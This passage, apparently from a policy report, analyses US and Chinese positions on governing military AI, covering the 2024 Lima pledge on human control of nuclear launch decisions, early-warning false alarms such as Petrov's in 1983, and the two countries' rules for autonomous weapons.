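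The United States will even sign multilateral texts if they are loose enough. It declined to join the statement from the Paris AI summit in February 2025, but a year later both it and China endorsed the Delhi Declaration, according to Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*. The declaration is non-binding, and Kratsios apparently saw no contradiction between endorsing it and repeating at the same summit that the administration totally rejected global governance of AI.

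### Trump's statements and the term "super intelligence"

Trump's language has been harsher than his policy. Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reports that in his speech to the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026, he rejected any attempt to build a "globalist scheme" to control AI. He also repeated his view that warnings about AI safety were a hoax, but said that law enforcement agencies would rein in the industry if necessary, according to The Straits Times' *Trump at UN* (2026). Two days later, in the post asking to leave AI exactly where it was, he added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" On 26 September he told reporters that the country "is not going to be putting on brakes" and compared predictions of AI disaster with those about global warming.

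The June order gives some idea of what Trump meant by mentioning the Department of Justice (DOJ). In it, he told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers or commit other crimes, under existing fraud and hacking laws. Such prosecution usually comes after the harm. It can deter criminals who use AI, but it is poorly suited to systems that act in ways no one intended, and it cannot govern how another country's armed forces use their weapons.

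On 29 September, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI. The White House announced the change in *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). Trump had first polled his social media followers, and 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to "super" over "superior", according to Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (2026). Six technology leaders, including Sundar Pichai of Google and Elon Musk of xAI, signed a document that Trump posted. Compton's *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) described it as a separate accord.

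For now, SI means whatever American law already defines as AI, and Trump gave Kratsios 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress. Researchers had long used "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical system that surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field. The two meanings could cause misunderstandings in a negotiation. An American promise to keep SI under human control might sound like a pledge about enormously powerful future machines, when under the official definition it would cover a program that sorts email. A proposal to ban superintelligence could sound in Washington like a proposal to ban all AI. Giella (2026) found in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that American agencies have not settled on one term either.

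Trump has occasionally sounded more cautious. In Shenzhen he called AI "almost completely good" but said "we have to be very careful" in managing its bad elements. On 4 December he said it "might be too super" at times and needed a little care. He did not say what that care would involve, and neither remark committed the government to anything.

### What changed after Biden, and what did not

In October 2023, Biden issued his main order on AI, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*. It opened by describing AI's potential "for both promise and peril" and listed fraud, bias, lost jobs and threats to national security among the dangers. The order required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government. In *House Document 118-75*, Biden told Congress that he was using emergency economic powers for two of the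 order's provisions, which dealt with foreigners renting American computing power.

Trump rescinded that order in January 2025. He also repealed Biden's "diffusion framework", which sorted countries into tiers for AI chip exports. Kratsios complained that it had put partners such as India in a second tier. In Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance urged other governments to talk about opportunity instead of safety. In June 2026, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) listed the removal of Biden's "overreaching and harmful" policies among the president's achievements.

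Voluntary access had replaced compulsory reporting, and officials now described safety in their speeches as an excuse for bureaucracy. But in the Action Plan, the administration told agencies to fund research on controlling AI systems and on interpretability, which tries to explain how models reach their answers. It also called for more testing of advanced models. These projects were familiar from the Biden years, but Trump's officials presented them as a way to make AI more useful, especially to the armed forces.

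Military policy changed later than civilian policy. Biden's 2024 rule on nuclear decisions outlasted his main AI order by well over a year, and the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons stayed in force through 2025. Export controls on China remained in place after Trump took office, although he has loosened them for some chips. Trump's November 2026 rule on foreign data centres addresses much the same problem as Biden's provisions on rented computing power, and it restores some of the restrictions on third countries that Trump's officials had criticised.

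Neither Biden nor Trump offered to put American military AI under an international authority. The Biden administration worked harder to recruit other countries, but it asked them to endorse only a voluntary declaration on military AI. Trump's officials go further and openly refuse international control.

### Americans who want more restraint

Some of the pressure for international rules comes from the industry that Trump says he is protecting. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told the Security Council on 23 September 2026 that no leader, company or nation could manage AI alone. He suggested starting with agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then building ways for governments to check each other's promises, and then a global alert system. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for rapid sharing of information about incidents.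 He added that his company had slowed its own development before and would do so again, which is hard to reconcile with the common claim that competition prevents companies from slowing down. Six days later, Amodei and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among those who signed Trump's document on super intelligence, so companies that want shared rules may not be willing to oppose him in public.

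The industry is divided. Roytburg cited Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, as one leader who did not share the two men's position. Yet Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, has urged leaders not to allow a "handover" of society to AI. He found it hard to imagine people keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build better AI systems without limit.

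In Congress, some members agree with the executives that AI development should slow down. Others want restraint mainly from China, and have renewed their push for stricter export controls. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft ban on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons fits neither position. Most of the administration's arguments against international control don't apply to the ban, because it would restrict the American government itself and would not require a UN body or China's agreement.

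## Human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons

At their meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This is the clearest promise about AI and weapons that both governments have put in writing, and one of the narrowest. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before. According to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), when a reporter asked how imminent the danger was, he replied that he did not think anyone was about to hand nuclear weapons to AI. He was worried about the longer-term risk that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on anything about either technology.

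### The American and Chinese wording

The two governments published the sentence separately, in almost identical versions that share the same thirteen words after the opening. The White House wrote that "the two leaders affirmed" the need for human control, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs wrote in *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024) that "the two Presidents stressed" it.

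Both governments put the promise of human control in a paragraph about AI, which makes the intention plain, though neither mentioned AI in the sentence itself. China's state news agency, Xinhua, added in its English report, *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024), that humans should have control "instead of AI". Read literally, however, the promise would also rule out an automatic launch system that did not use AI.

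The Chinese text is slightly more ambiguous. Han and Yang, reporting for Xinhua from Lima, gave it as 应维持由人类控制核武器使用的决定. This can mean either that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, or that governments should uphold a decision to have humans control the use of nuclear weapons, which might cover more than the choice to use them. The ministry's English translation and the American text both have the first meaning.

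The two accounts differ less in the sentence on nuclear weapons than in the text around it. The White House reported that the leaders had also affirmed the need to address the risks of AI systems and improve AI safety, and had stressed the need to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". The main Chinese readout omits both points and instead mentions international cooperation and "AI for good for all". Later the same day, the ministry posted a second account by its spokesperson, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), which listed both points among the "common understandings" of the meeting. Beijing had evidently agreed to the whole American paragraph, but included only the sentence on nuclear weapons, and not the one on military AI, in the readout that most people would read.

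### From the 2022 pledge to Lima

The United States, Britain and France had made a wider promise two years earlier in a working paper for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022). They committed to keep "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. Those actions include warning a leader that an attack is under way and carrying out the leader's order. They also said they maintained procedures to give leaders enough time in a crisis to gather information and consider their response.

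The Biden administration then tried to bring China in. Sullivan suggested that the nuclear powers could agree to require "a human in the loop for command, control and deployment" of nuclear weapons, according to the Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks*. Before the Woodside summit in November 2023, the South China Morning Post predicted that Biden and Xi would pledge to keep AI out of the control of nuclear warheads. They made no such pledge and, according to Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon*, did not even set up formal talks on the subject.

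China had another chance to endorse human control of nuclear weapons use in September 2024, at a summit on responsible military AI in Seoul. The summit's text, REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain* (2024), repeated the wording of the 2022 pledge almost exactly, including "informing and executing". It was not legally binding, and Fortune (2024) noted that it set no penalties for breaking it. About 60 of the roughly 100 countries present endorsed it. China, which had endorsed the previous summit's text, sent a delegation but did not endorse this one.

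Chinese officials never publicly explained their refusal of the Seoul text. The head of the delegation, Ma Shengkun, had asked major powers to be prudent and to respect each other's security concerns. The party-owned Global Times, in *Chinese delegation elaborates on China's principles of AI governance at summit* (2024), accused foreign media of hyping the refusal, then listed China's principles without explaining which of them the text conflicted with. The refusal may have had little to do with nuclear weapons, since the clause on them was half of one paragraph out of twenty. But the White House had already disclosed that China would not commit on this point, according to GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment*.

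Sullivan later gave two explanations in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026): Chinese officials are inherently sceptical of American proposals to reduce risk, and Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies. Agreeing with Washington would have exposed a difference between Beijing and Moscow. Taiwan was another obstacle. In July 2024 China broke off nuclear risk-reduction talks with the United States, citing American arms sales to the island, according to Davenport's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026).

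China also objects to this kind of proposal on principle. In its November 2025 white paper on arms control, China's State Council Information Office argued that no measure for reducing nuclear risk can suit every nuclear power, because their forces and policies differ so much. It wanted the other nuclear powers to give up the option of using nuclear weapons first. An American promise that a human will decide whether to start a nuclear war may seem inadequate to a Chinese official, because it leaves that option open.

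Two months after Seoul, China agreed to the Lima sentence. When asked what had changed, Sullivan said only that the two sides now had an agreement they had not had at Woodside, and invited the reporters to "fill in the gaps". He later said the negotiation had taken more than a year. Unofficial talks had gone on for longer. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* gives credit to five years of meetings between American and Chinese experts, which the think tank ran with Tsinghua University in Beijing.

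China probably accepted the Lima statement partly because it promised less than the Seoul document China had turned down. The Lima text leaves out the words "informing and executing", which were in the Seoul document. The Lima statement also came from a bilateral meeting, so China did not have to sign up to nineteen other paragraphs or be seen joining a group of mostly American allies. Xi also had a reason to want a success that week, since Biden had two months left in office and both leaders were talking about a stable handover to Trump.

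### What the "decision to use" includes

The use of nuclear weapons comes at the end of a chain of events. Satellites and radars pick up signs of a launch. Officers or software work out whether it is an attack and where it is heading. Planners have already matched weapons to targets and prepared a set of options. A leader chooses one, or none. The order goes out to the crews, who check that it is genuine and launch. The Lima sentence applies to the leader's choice, but how many of the steps before and after that choice it also covers is open to argument.

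On any ordinary reading, the commitment to human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons does not cover early warning, because a computer that reports a launch has not decided to use a weapon. On that reading, either government could replace every analyst in its warning centres with software and still keep the commitment.

It is less certain whether the agreement covers attack assessment. If software calculates that 200 missiles will land in eleven minutes, a leader who believes it may feel there is only one possible response. Arguably, the software has then made the decision in effect. But the American and Chinese negotiators had the word "informing" available to describe this stage and did not use it, so it would be hard for either country to accuse the other of a breach on these grounds.

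**Targeting** falls only partly within the decision to use nuclear weapons. A leader who did not know what the weapons would hit could hardly be in control of that decision. But leaders don't draw up target lists, and the statement on human control would allow an AI system to prepare every option as long as a person chose one.

Delegation in advance is the most troublesome case. Declassified documents show that President Dwight Eisenhower authorised some American commanders to use nuclear weapons if they were attacked and could not reach him. That arrangement fits the Lima sentence, since the commanders were human. But a leader could instead sign an order telling a computer to launch if it detected nuclear explosions on the capital and lost contact with the government. The leader could claim to have made the decision by signing the order. That claim is weak if control includes the power to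 stop a system as well as to start it, because there might be nobody left to stop the computer by the time it acted. The text does not settle the matter, though a promise to "maintain" human control suggests control that lasts until the weapons are used.

Human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons does not cover dangerous steps short of use, or AI that attacks another country's command network. If software raised the alert level or sent mobile missiles out of their garrisons, people would still make the final choice, but the other side would see the missiles move and might think they were being prepared for use. Experts from both countries warned in AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) that an AI system interfering with a command network could leave Washington or Beijing minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked.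 Each leader would still fully control his own weapons but might be wrong about what had happened.

### Thirty minutes from launch to impact

An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to reach a target on the other side of the world, and the leader of the country under attack has only part of that time to decide whether to launch in response. The Pentagon's annual report on the Chinese military, published in December 2025, said that China's infrared satellites can reportedly detect a missile within 90 seconds of launch and get an alert to a command centre within three to four minutes. Suppose it then takes eight minutes to assess the attack and get the leader on a secure line, and that crews need ten minutes to receive an order, confirm it and launch before their own missiles are destroyed. Under these assumptions, which are not extreme, the leader would have about eight minutes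 to decide.

The real decision time could be shorter. In his memoir *From the Shadows* (1996), Robert Gates, a former American defence secretary, described a false alarm during Jimmy Carter's presidency. Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was woken at three in the morning with a report of 220 Soviet missiles, soon revised to 2,200. By Gates's account, Brzezinski knew that the president had between three and seven minutes to order retaliation. He was about a minute from calling Carter when his military assistant rang again to say that the other warning systems showed nothing.

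The eight-minute version could also include an AI system that combines the satellite and radar data, classifies the event as an attack on the country's missile silos with 97% confidence, and recommends one of four prepared responses. An officer reads this to the leader, who asks whether it is certain. The officer, who has seen only the system's output, repeats the 97% figure, and the leader approves the recommended response.

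This satisfies the Lima sentence, because a person made the decision, could have refused and knew what the order meant. But everything the leader knew about the attack came from the machine, and there was no time to find out more. Experiments can test how people respond to a machine's advice under such pressure, but even a leader with perfect judgment would have faced this problem, because there was no other evidence to judge.

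The warning system's confidence figure could make things worse. If the system gave a convincing false alarm once every ten years, and a real attack of the kind it is meant to detect came once in a thousand years, leaders would receive a hundred false alarms for every true one. An alarm on an ordinary day would then have roughly a 1% chance of being real, whatever confidence figure the system displayed. During a war over Taiwan the chance would be much higher, but nobody could say by how much. A leader needs an estimate of how likely an attack was before the alarm more than the system's reading of the sensors, and that estimate is a political judgment about whether the other side would really attack.

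The arrangement would be much harder to defend under the 2022 wording. Classifying a launch is surely an action "critical to informing" a nuclear decision, so people would have to control that step too, for instance by having analysts check the raw data and report separately. The wording still leaves gaps, because "involvement" is a weak requirement and each government decides which actions are critical.

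AI is only part of the problem. The leader is short of time mainly because of a plan to launch before the enemy's missiles land. A country with enough submarines and mobile missiles to survive a first strike can wait to see whether the missiles land. AI might also help if it sorted the data faster and left people more time to think, but the danger is that commanders would use that time to launch sooner.

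### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system alerted a bunker south of Moscow that the United States had launched a missile, then four more. The computer rated the warning's reliability at the highest level. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had to tell his superiors whether the warning was real.

Petrov reported the warning as a false alarm. He reasoned that the United States would not begin a nuclear war with five missiles, and he did not fully trust the new system. He also called radar operators, who had seen nothing. But he told the BBC in 2013 that they were only a support service, and that the protocol required him to base his decision on the computer. He said that if he had passed the warning on, "nobody would have said a word against it". The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected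 off high clouds for the glare of rocket engines.

The Soviet arrangement met the standard that Biden and Xi later set, because the leaders in Moscow decided whether to use nuclear weapons and Petrov had no power to launch them. It would still have met that standard if the Soviet Union had replaced Petrov with a program that forwarded every high-reliability alert. The human judgment that mattered that night was about whether an attack was happening, which came one step before the decision covered by the Lima sentence.

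A machine might have done what Petrov did. A programmer could easily write a rule that treats an attack by five missiles as implausible, or one that waits for radar to confirm a satellite warning. A modern system might also have recognised the clouds. But somebody has to think of such a rule beforehand. No country has recorded a real nuclear attack by long-range missiles, so engineers would have to train and test their software on simulations, and the designers of the 1983 system had not adequately simulated the sunlight that caused the false alarm.

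People were not a reliable safeguard either. Petrov told the BBC that he was the only officer on his team with a civilian education, and that his colleagues were professional soldiers trained to give and obey orders. He thought it lucky that he had been on shift. It is also unclear how close the world came to war. Pavel Podvig, who studies Soviet and Russian nuclear forces, has argued that Soviet commanders would not have launched on a satellite warning alone. If so, the main protection was the requirement for a second source of evidence, and Petrov's good sense was an additional protection. A useful rule for AI in early warning would probably copy that requirement, so that no alert is reported to the leader as an attack until a separate sensor and a separate group of people have confirmed it.

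### Nuclear command in the two countries

In the United States, the president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. The president may consult advisers but does not need their consent, and the defence secretary cannot veto the order. The country keeps land-based missiles ready to launch within minutes and has never promised not to use nuclear weapons first.

A president could decide on nuclear use over several days, in the middle of a conventional war that was going badly. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, quotes Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, as wanting "rationally employable, limited options" for managing escalation. To choose such an option, the president would need a forecast of how the enemy would respond. If an AI model produced the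 forecast, the president would have time to question it but might still have no good way of telling whether it was right.

China describes its command as "highly centralized" under the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs. It has not said publicly whether Xi could order a launch alone or would need other members to agree. Since its first nuclear test in 1964, China has promised not to use nuclear weapons first at any time or under any circumstances. Consistent with that promise, for decades it kept a small arsenal, stored most warheads apart from their missiles and planned to retaliate after being hit, so its leaders did not need to rely on computer warnings of an attack.

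China's government said in its white paper that it was improving its "strategic early warning, command and control, missile penetration, and rapid response". The Pentagon believes China is moving to what it calls an early-warning counterstrike, in which China would detect incoming missiles and launch its own before they arrived. In its report, the Pentagon also estimated that China had probably loaded more than 100 missiles into its new silos. Because silos cannot move, China would have a reason to launch those missiles before an attack could destroy them.

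Chinese officials can argue that launching on warning is consistent with no first use because the enemy has already fired, but this holds only if the warning is right. If it were a false alarm, China's retaliation would be the first use of nuclear weapons in the war, and would unintentionally break the government's oldest nuclear promise. The more China relies on quick warning, the more its no-first-use policy depends on the accuracy of the system that classifies a launch. The Lima sentence does not cover that classification. The United States runs the same risk of starting a war by mistake, though it would not be breaking a pledge.

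*China, the US, and Averting Nuclear Gotterdammerung*, a paper from the Washington think tank CEPA, draws on a Defense Intelligence Agency report to suggest that Beijing may reserve the right to reconsider its no-first-use pledge if a war threatened the state's existence. If that is correct, Chinese leaders, like American ones, could also face a slower decision about using nuclear weapons, with AI estimating how badly a conventional war was going.

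### American law on AI and nuclear use

On 23 December 2024, five weeks after the Lima meeting, Biden signed the annual defence act. Section 1638 makes it American policy that the use of AI should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards. The section mentions the working of the weapons, the checking of messages from commanders, and the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires "positive human actions".

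The law therefore covers the stages after the decision, which the Lima sentence does not clearly cover. If the Pentagon followed the law, a computer could not turn a president's order into a launch without people taking part. But it does not address early warning or attack assessment. It is also a statement of policy that uses "should", sets no penalty and bans no particular system, so an administration that interpreted it loosely would be difficult to challenge.

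The prohibition in the Senate committee's draft of June 2026 would be firmer than the Lima sentence, but its scope is about the same. Biden's 2024 rule, which Trump appears to have rescinded, also covered the steps that inform the president's decision. If the Senate's text became law, the United States would have a stronger ban on something nobody was planning to do, but no public rule covering those earlier steps, where the 1983 false alarm occurred.

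### The Lima sentence since January 2025

When Sullivan was asked in Lima whether Trump's team had given any assurance that it would keep the agreement, he answered, "No, obviously not." Leaving aside their UN votes on AI in nuclear command, neither government seems to have repeated the agreement's wording in any account of a Trump-Xi meeting, and neither has disowned it.

In Beijing in May 2026, Trump raised what he called "denuclearization" and said he had received a very positive response. But Davenport found no mention of nuclear arms control in the statement by China's foreign minister, Wang Yi. Both governments said they wanted a "constructive" relationship of "strategic stability". In nuclear policy, strategic stability usually means that neither side has a reason to strike first, but Chinese officials were using the term for the whole relationship, including trade. The Washington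 summit in September produced no formal agreement on AI (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026).

The white paper from China's State Council Information Office is a more telling case, because it lists such promises. Its chapter on nuclear weapons cites a 1998 declaration by China and the United States that they would not aim nuclear weapons at each other, a similar statement by five nuclear powers in 2000, and the five powers' 2022 joint statement that a nuclear war must never be fought. The chapter doesn't mention the Lima agreement, which was only a year old. The government may have left it out because it thought of it as an AI agreement, or as an agreement with Biden.

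Other nuclear agreements have fared worse. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026, and the NPT conference that spring ended without an agreed document. Perry World House still sees more room for cooperation on issues that involve both AI and nuclear weapons than on other issues in either field. This is plausible for a promise like the one made in Lima, which doesn't require either country to give up weapons, but less so for early warning, where each side would have to discuss the systems it most wants to hide.

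The Shenzhen understanding on human involvement in military decisions, as Reuters reported it, might partially renew the promise Biden and Xi made in Lima. It would cover the decision to use nuclear weapons and, arguably, an officer's judgment that an alarm is real, which the Lima sentence leaves out. But Bessent spoke of involvement, which is weaker than the control Biden and Xi promised, because an officer who only read a computer's conclusion aloud to the president would be involved without controlling the judgment.

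## Autonomous weapons under Chinese and American definitions

Neither government wants a machine to decide on nuclear war, so both can easily promise human control over that decision. Autonomous weapons are a harder case, because armies want weapons that can still find their targets when the enemy jams radio signals. China has proposed a ban on autonomous weapons, but one so narrow that it probably covers nothing any country plans to build. The United States doesn't ban any kind of autonomous weapon, though senior officials must approve many of them before American forces can use them. The Congressional Research Service noted in March 2026 that governments have no agreed international definition of these weapons.

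### China's five criteria

China proposed its definition in 2018 at talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). It developed the idea in China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), where it lists five basic characteristics of an unacceptable weapon:

- **Lethality:** it carries enough explosive, or some other means, to kill.
- **Autonomy:** people do not intervene or exercise control "during the entire process of executing a task".
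- **Impossibility of termination:** once the weapon has started, nobody can stop it.
- **Indiscriminate killing:** it kills and maims "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets".
- **Evolution:** it learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

China suggests a treaty ban for weapons with "all of the five characteristics", so a weapon with only four would escape. An ordinary anti-personnel landmine kills, needs no operator, cannot be called off and does not distinguish a soldier from a child. But it learns nothing, so it would pass. (China might also reply that a mine is automatic and not autonomous, a distinction it wants other states to draw.)

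The last two criteria leave almost nothing in the banned category. A weapon that attacked regardless of its target would be as dangerous to the army that launched it as to the enemy, and the laws of war already prohibit indiscriminate attacks. A weapon that developed abilities its makers had not expected would be very hard to test, and no commander could plan operations with it. A manufacturer that wanted to build one anyway could still avoid the ban by adding a stop command or having a person approve one step of the mission.

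China also writes that the characteristics "should include but not limited to" these five. If a weapon must have every characteristic to be banned, each one added would narrow the ban. The phrase could instead mean that a weapon might be unacceptable for some other reason, but China doesn't give one.

China suggests using the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers as a model. It prohibits countries from using such lasers or transferring them to others, but not from making them. Similarly, according to Stop Killer Robots (2018), a coalition that wants a ban, the Chinese delegation told campaigners in 2018 that China supported banning the use of fully autonomous weapons, but not their development or production. If that is still China's view, the ban it supports would allow a country to build and store even a weapon with all five features.

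### The 2021 position paper and the split into two categories

In December 2021, between the two versions of the criteria, China submitted a position paper on regulating military uses of AI to a CCW review conference. It covered military AI in general and proposed ways to manage the security risks. The first part of the 2022 working paper has almost the same title and probably summarizes the position paper. In that part, China asks countries to be prudent, to comply with international humanitarian law, and to balance humanitarian concerns against "legitimate defense development", all of which a government could accept without giving up a weapon.

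The 2022 paper went further by dividing autonomous weapons into unacceptable ones, which states should prohibit, and acceptable ones, which they should regulate. An acceptable weapon may be highly autonomous, but it must always be under human control and comply with the laws of war, and people must be able to suspend it "at any time". Each country would decide how to enforce this.

Some weapons fit neither of China's two categories, unacceptable and acceptable. For example, a drone that attacks only tanks and never learns, but that nobody can recall, lacks two of the features needed for the ban. It also fails the test for acceptable weapons, because people cannot suspend it. China doesn't say what should happen to such weapons, which include many that armies want.

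China has not withdrawn the criteria, but it has done little to promote them recently. *Working paper* (2025), which China submitted to the CCW that November, cites the 2021 position paper and calls the treaty the most appropriate forum for the subject, but does not repeat the five features. In its arms control white paper, published the same day, China asks for "all relevant weapons systems" to be under human control, a demand that on its face is much broader than the ban.

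### Directive 3000.09

The American rule is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. China has proposed its criteria to other countries, but it has no known public equivalent of the directive for its own army.

The central requirement is that weapons be designed so that people can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". The department does not specify how much judgment is appropriate or when a person must exercise it. Other requirements are more concrete. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area that its commander and operator intended, and if it can't, it must break off or request further input from the operator. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls and have clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

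The Pentagon decides how strictly to review a weapon mainly by whether the operator or the weapon selects the target. The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon selects the target, which can be a "specific target group" such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. All tanks of one model do not count as such a group, so a missile is semi-autonomous if the operator sends it after three tanks they have seen, but autonomous if it is set to hunt for any tank of that model.

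Autonomous weapons normally need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before entering operational use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer, take part both times. The third official is the under secretary for research at the first review and the under secretary for acquisition at the second. At the first review, the officials verify that the design allows for human judgment and takes account of the risk to people and objects that are not targets. Lawyers review the weapon at both stages. If its algorithms, targets or operating environment later change substantially, the weapon may need new approval.

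The department also requires realistic tests against an enemy who adapts, including a search for unanticipated behaviour. Before a weapon is fielded, testers must show that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct mistakes. The department sets no maximum error rate. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", so a weapon can pass even if it is expected to hit the wrong target occasionally.

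Four kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review, though not from the testing or the rule on human judgment:

- semi-autonomous weapons;
- weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles with people in them against sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and they attack only objects;
- supervised weapons that defend unmanned vehicles and vessels, again by attacking only objects;
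- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, for example by jamming them.

The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review "in cases of urgent military need". Congress has since passed a provision on notification of these waivers, which AGORA catalogues as *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the review has ever stopped a weapon. In 2019, seven years after the first version of the directive, a Pentagon spokesperson told the trade publication Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review. The publication suggested that either nobody had proposed a weapon autonomous and lethal enough to need one, or the programmes concerned had received waivers.

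Just Security found no reports that American forces had deployed a fully autonomous offensive weapon, but also no Pentagon statement ruling it out. It said the directive could naturally be read to mean that the Pentagon does not currently authorise such weapons. The directive lets officials approve them, so if none is authorised, it is because officials haven't approved one.

### Whether the 2023 version still applies

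Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon until about 3 September to update the directive. A week after he signed it, the Democratic senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth about the dangers of a rapid revision. He asked what the department would do to limit the risk if a new version shortened testing or reduced human judgment.

*AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) still cited the 2023 version as the Pentagon's rule on 16 September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has replaced it since, so the 2023 text is the latest that can safely be treated as American policy. There is some pressure to loosen it, because the Pentagon wants a new Autonomous Warfare Command to begin operating by October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*), and two rounds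 of approval for each new weapon would slow the command down.

The Pentagon's account of Directive 3000.09 doesn't match the text. In June 2026 an official claimed that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. But the directive explains how to get approval for weapons that work without a human in the loop. If the Pentagon wanted to require one, it could do so by adding a sentence to the new version.

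### Why Washington avoids "meaningful human control"

Many governments and campaigners for a ban want a rule requiring "meaningful human control" over weapons. American officials prefer "appropriate levels of human judgment". In a 2016 statement summarised by Just Security, the US mission to the UN said the standard is deliberately vague because the right level of judgment depends on the environment the weapon operates in. A ship's gun that shoots down missiles over open water may need less human involvement than a drone over a town.

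That is a good argument for a flexible standard, but "meaningful" is flexible too, and Just Security considers the two phrases equally ambiguous. The difference between "judgment" and "control" matters more. A commander can exercise judgment once, before launch, whereas control suggests a power that lasts throughout the weapon's flight. A pilot who fires a homing missile at an enemy aircraft has used judgment but often can't call the missile back. If control required a way to stop every weapon after launch, the United States would have to redesign or give up missiles it has used for decades.

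An operator can also have control without being able to exercise judgment. Someone who has two seconds to approve each target and sees only a coloured square on a screen can stop every attack, but has no basis for choosing which to stop. This arrangement might satisfy a rule that required only control, but it should not satisfy one that required judgment. This is the best argument for the American wording, though it supports requiring both control and judgment.

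The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill uses the Pentagon's phrase. It would also require commanders and operators to be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force, Liang reported. NOTUS found that the bill did not specify what the required judgment would look like. Responsibility is an even looser requirement than judgment because, as in China's white paper, it only establishes who is accountable for an attack.

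### A radar-hunting drone under both sets of rules

An example makes the differences easier to see. Suppose a commander plans to use a loitering munition much like Israel's Harpy to destroy the enemy's mobile air-defence radars. Before launch, the commander chooses a type of radar, an area twenty kilometres square and a limit of two hours, and checks that no friendly forces are using that type of radar there. The drone circles the area until it detects a radar signal, which its software compares with a stored library. If the signal matches, the drone dives at the radar. An operator sees this on a screen and has perhaps half a minute to call off the attack. If the drone finds no target within two hours, it crashes itself on empty ground.

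With a working recall link, the drone is an "operator-supervised" autonomous weapon under the American directive. It is autonomous because the commander chose a type of radar and the drone chooses which one to hit, and supervised because a person can intervene in time. The exemptions for supervised weapons cover only defence against incoming attacks. This drone searches for targets, so it needs senior approval before development and again before fielding. The fixed area and the two-hour limit would help it get approval.

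The classification depends on how much the commander knows. If reconnaissance had found three particular radars, and the commander sent the drone when and where its seeker would probably detect only those, the mission would be semi-autonomous. A drone built only for such missions would need no senior review, even with the same engine, seeker and warhead.

Under China's criteria, the drone is lethal, at least to the radar's crew, but it has none of the other four features. A person supervises it and can stop it, it attacks only one type of radar, and its library does not change. It also seems to qualify as acceptable if the commander uses it lawfully.

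Forty minutes into the mission, the enemy jams the link between the drone and its operator. Ten minutes later, an allied unit drives into the area with a captured radar of the type the drone is hunting and turns it on. The operator would call off the attack if the link were working, but without it the drone dives on the allied radar.

Under the directive, a weapon must break off its attack or request operator input if it can't complete the attack within the intended time and area. Losing contact does not by itself trigger this requirement, and this drone can still track the time and its position. (If the enemy also disrupted its navigation and it could no longer detect whether it was inside the area, it should stop attacking.) The Pentagon's reviewers could therefore approve a drone that continues its attack after losing contact, as long as testers had tried it under jamming, which the Department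 of Defense lists among the causes of failure.

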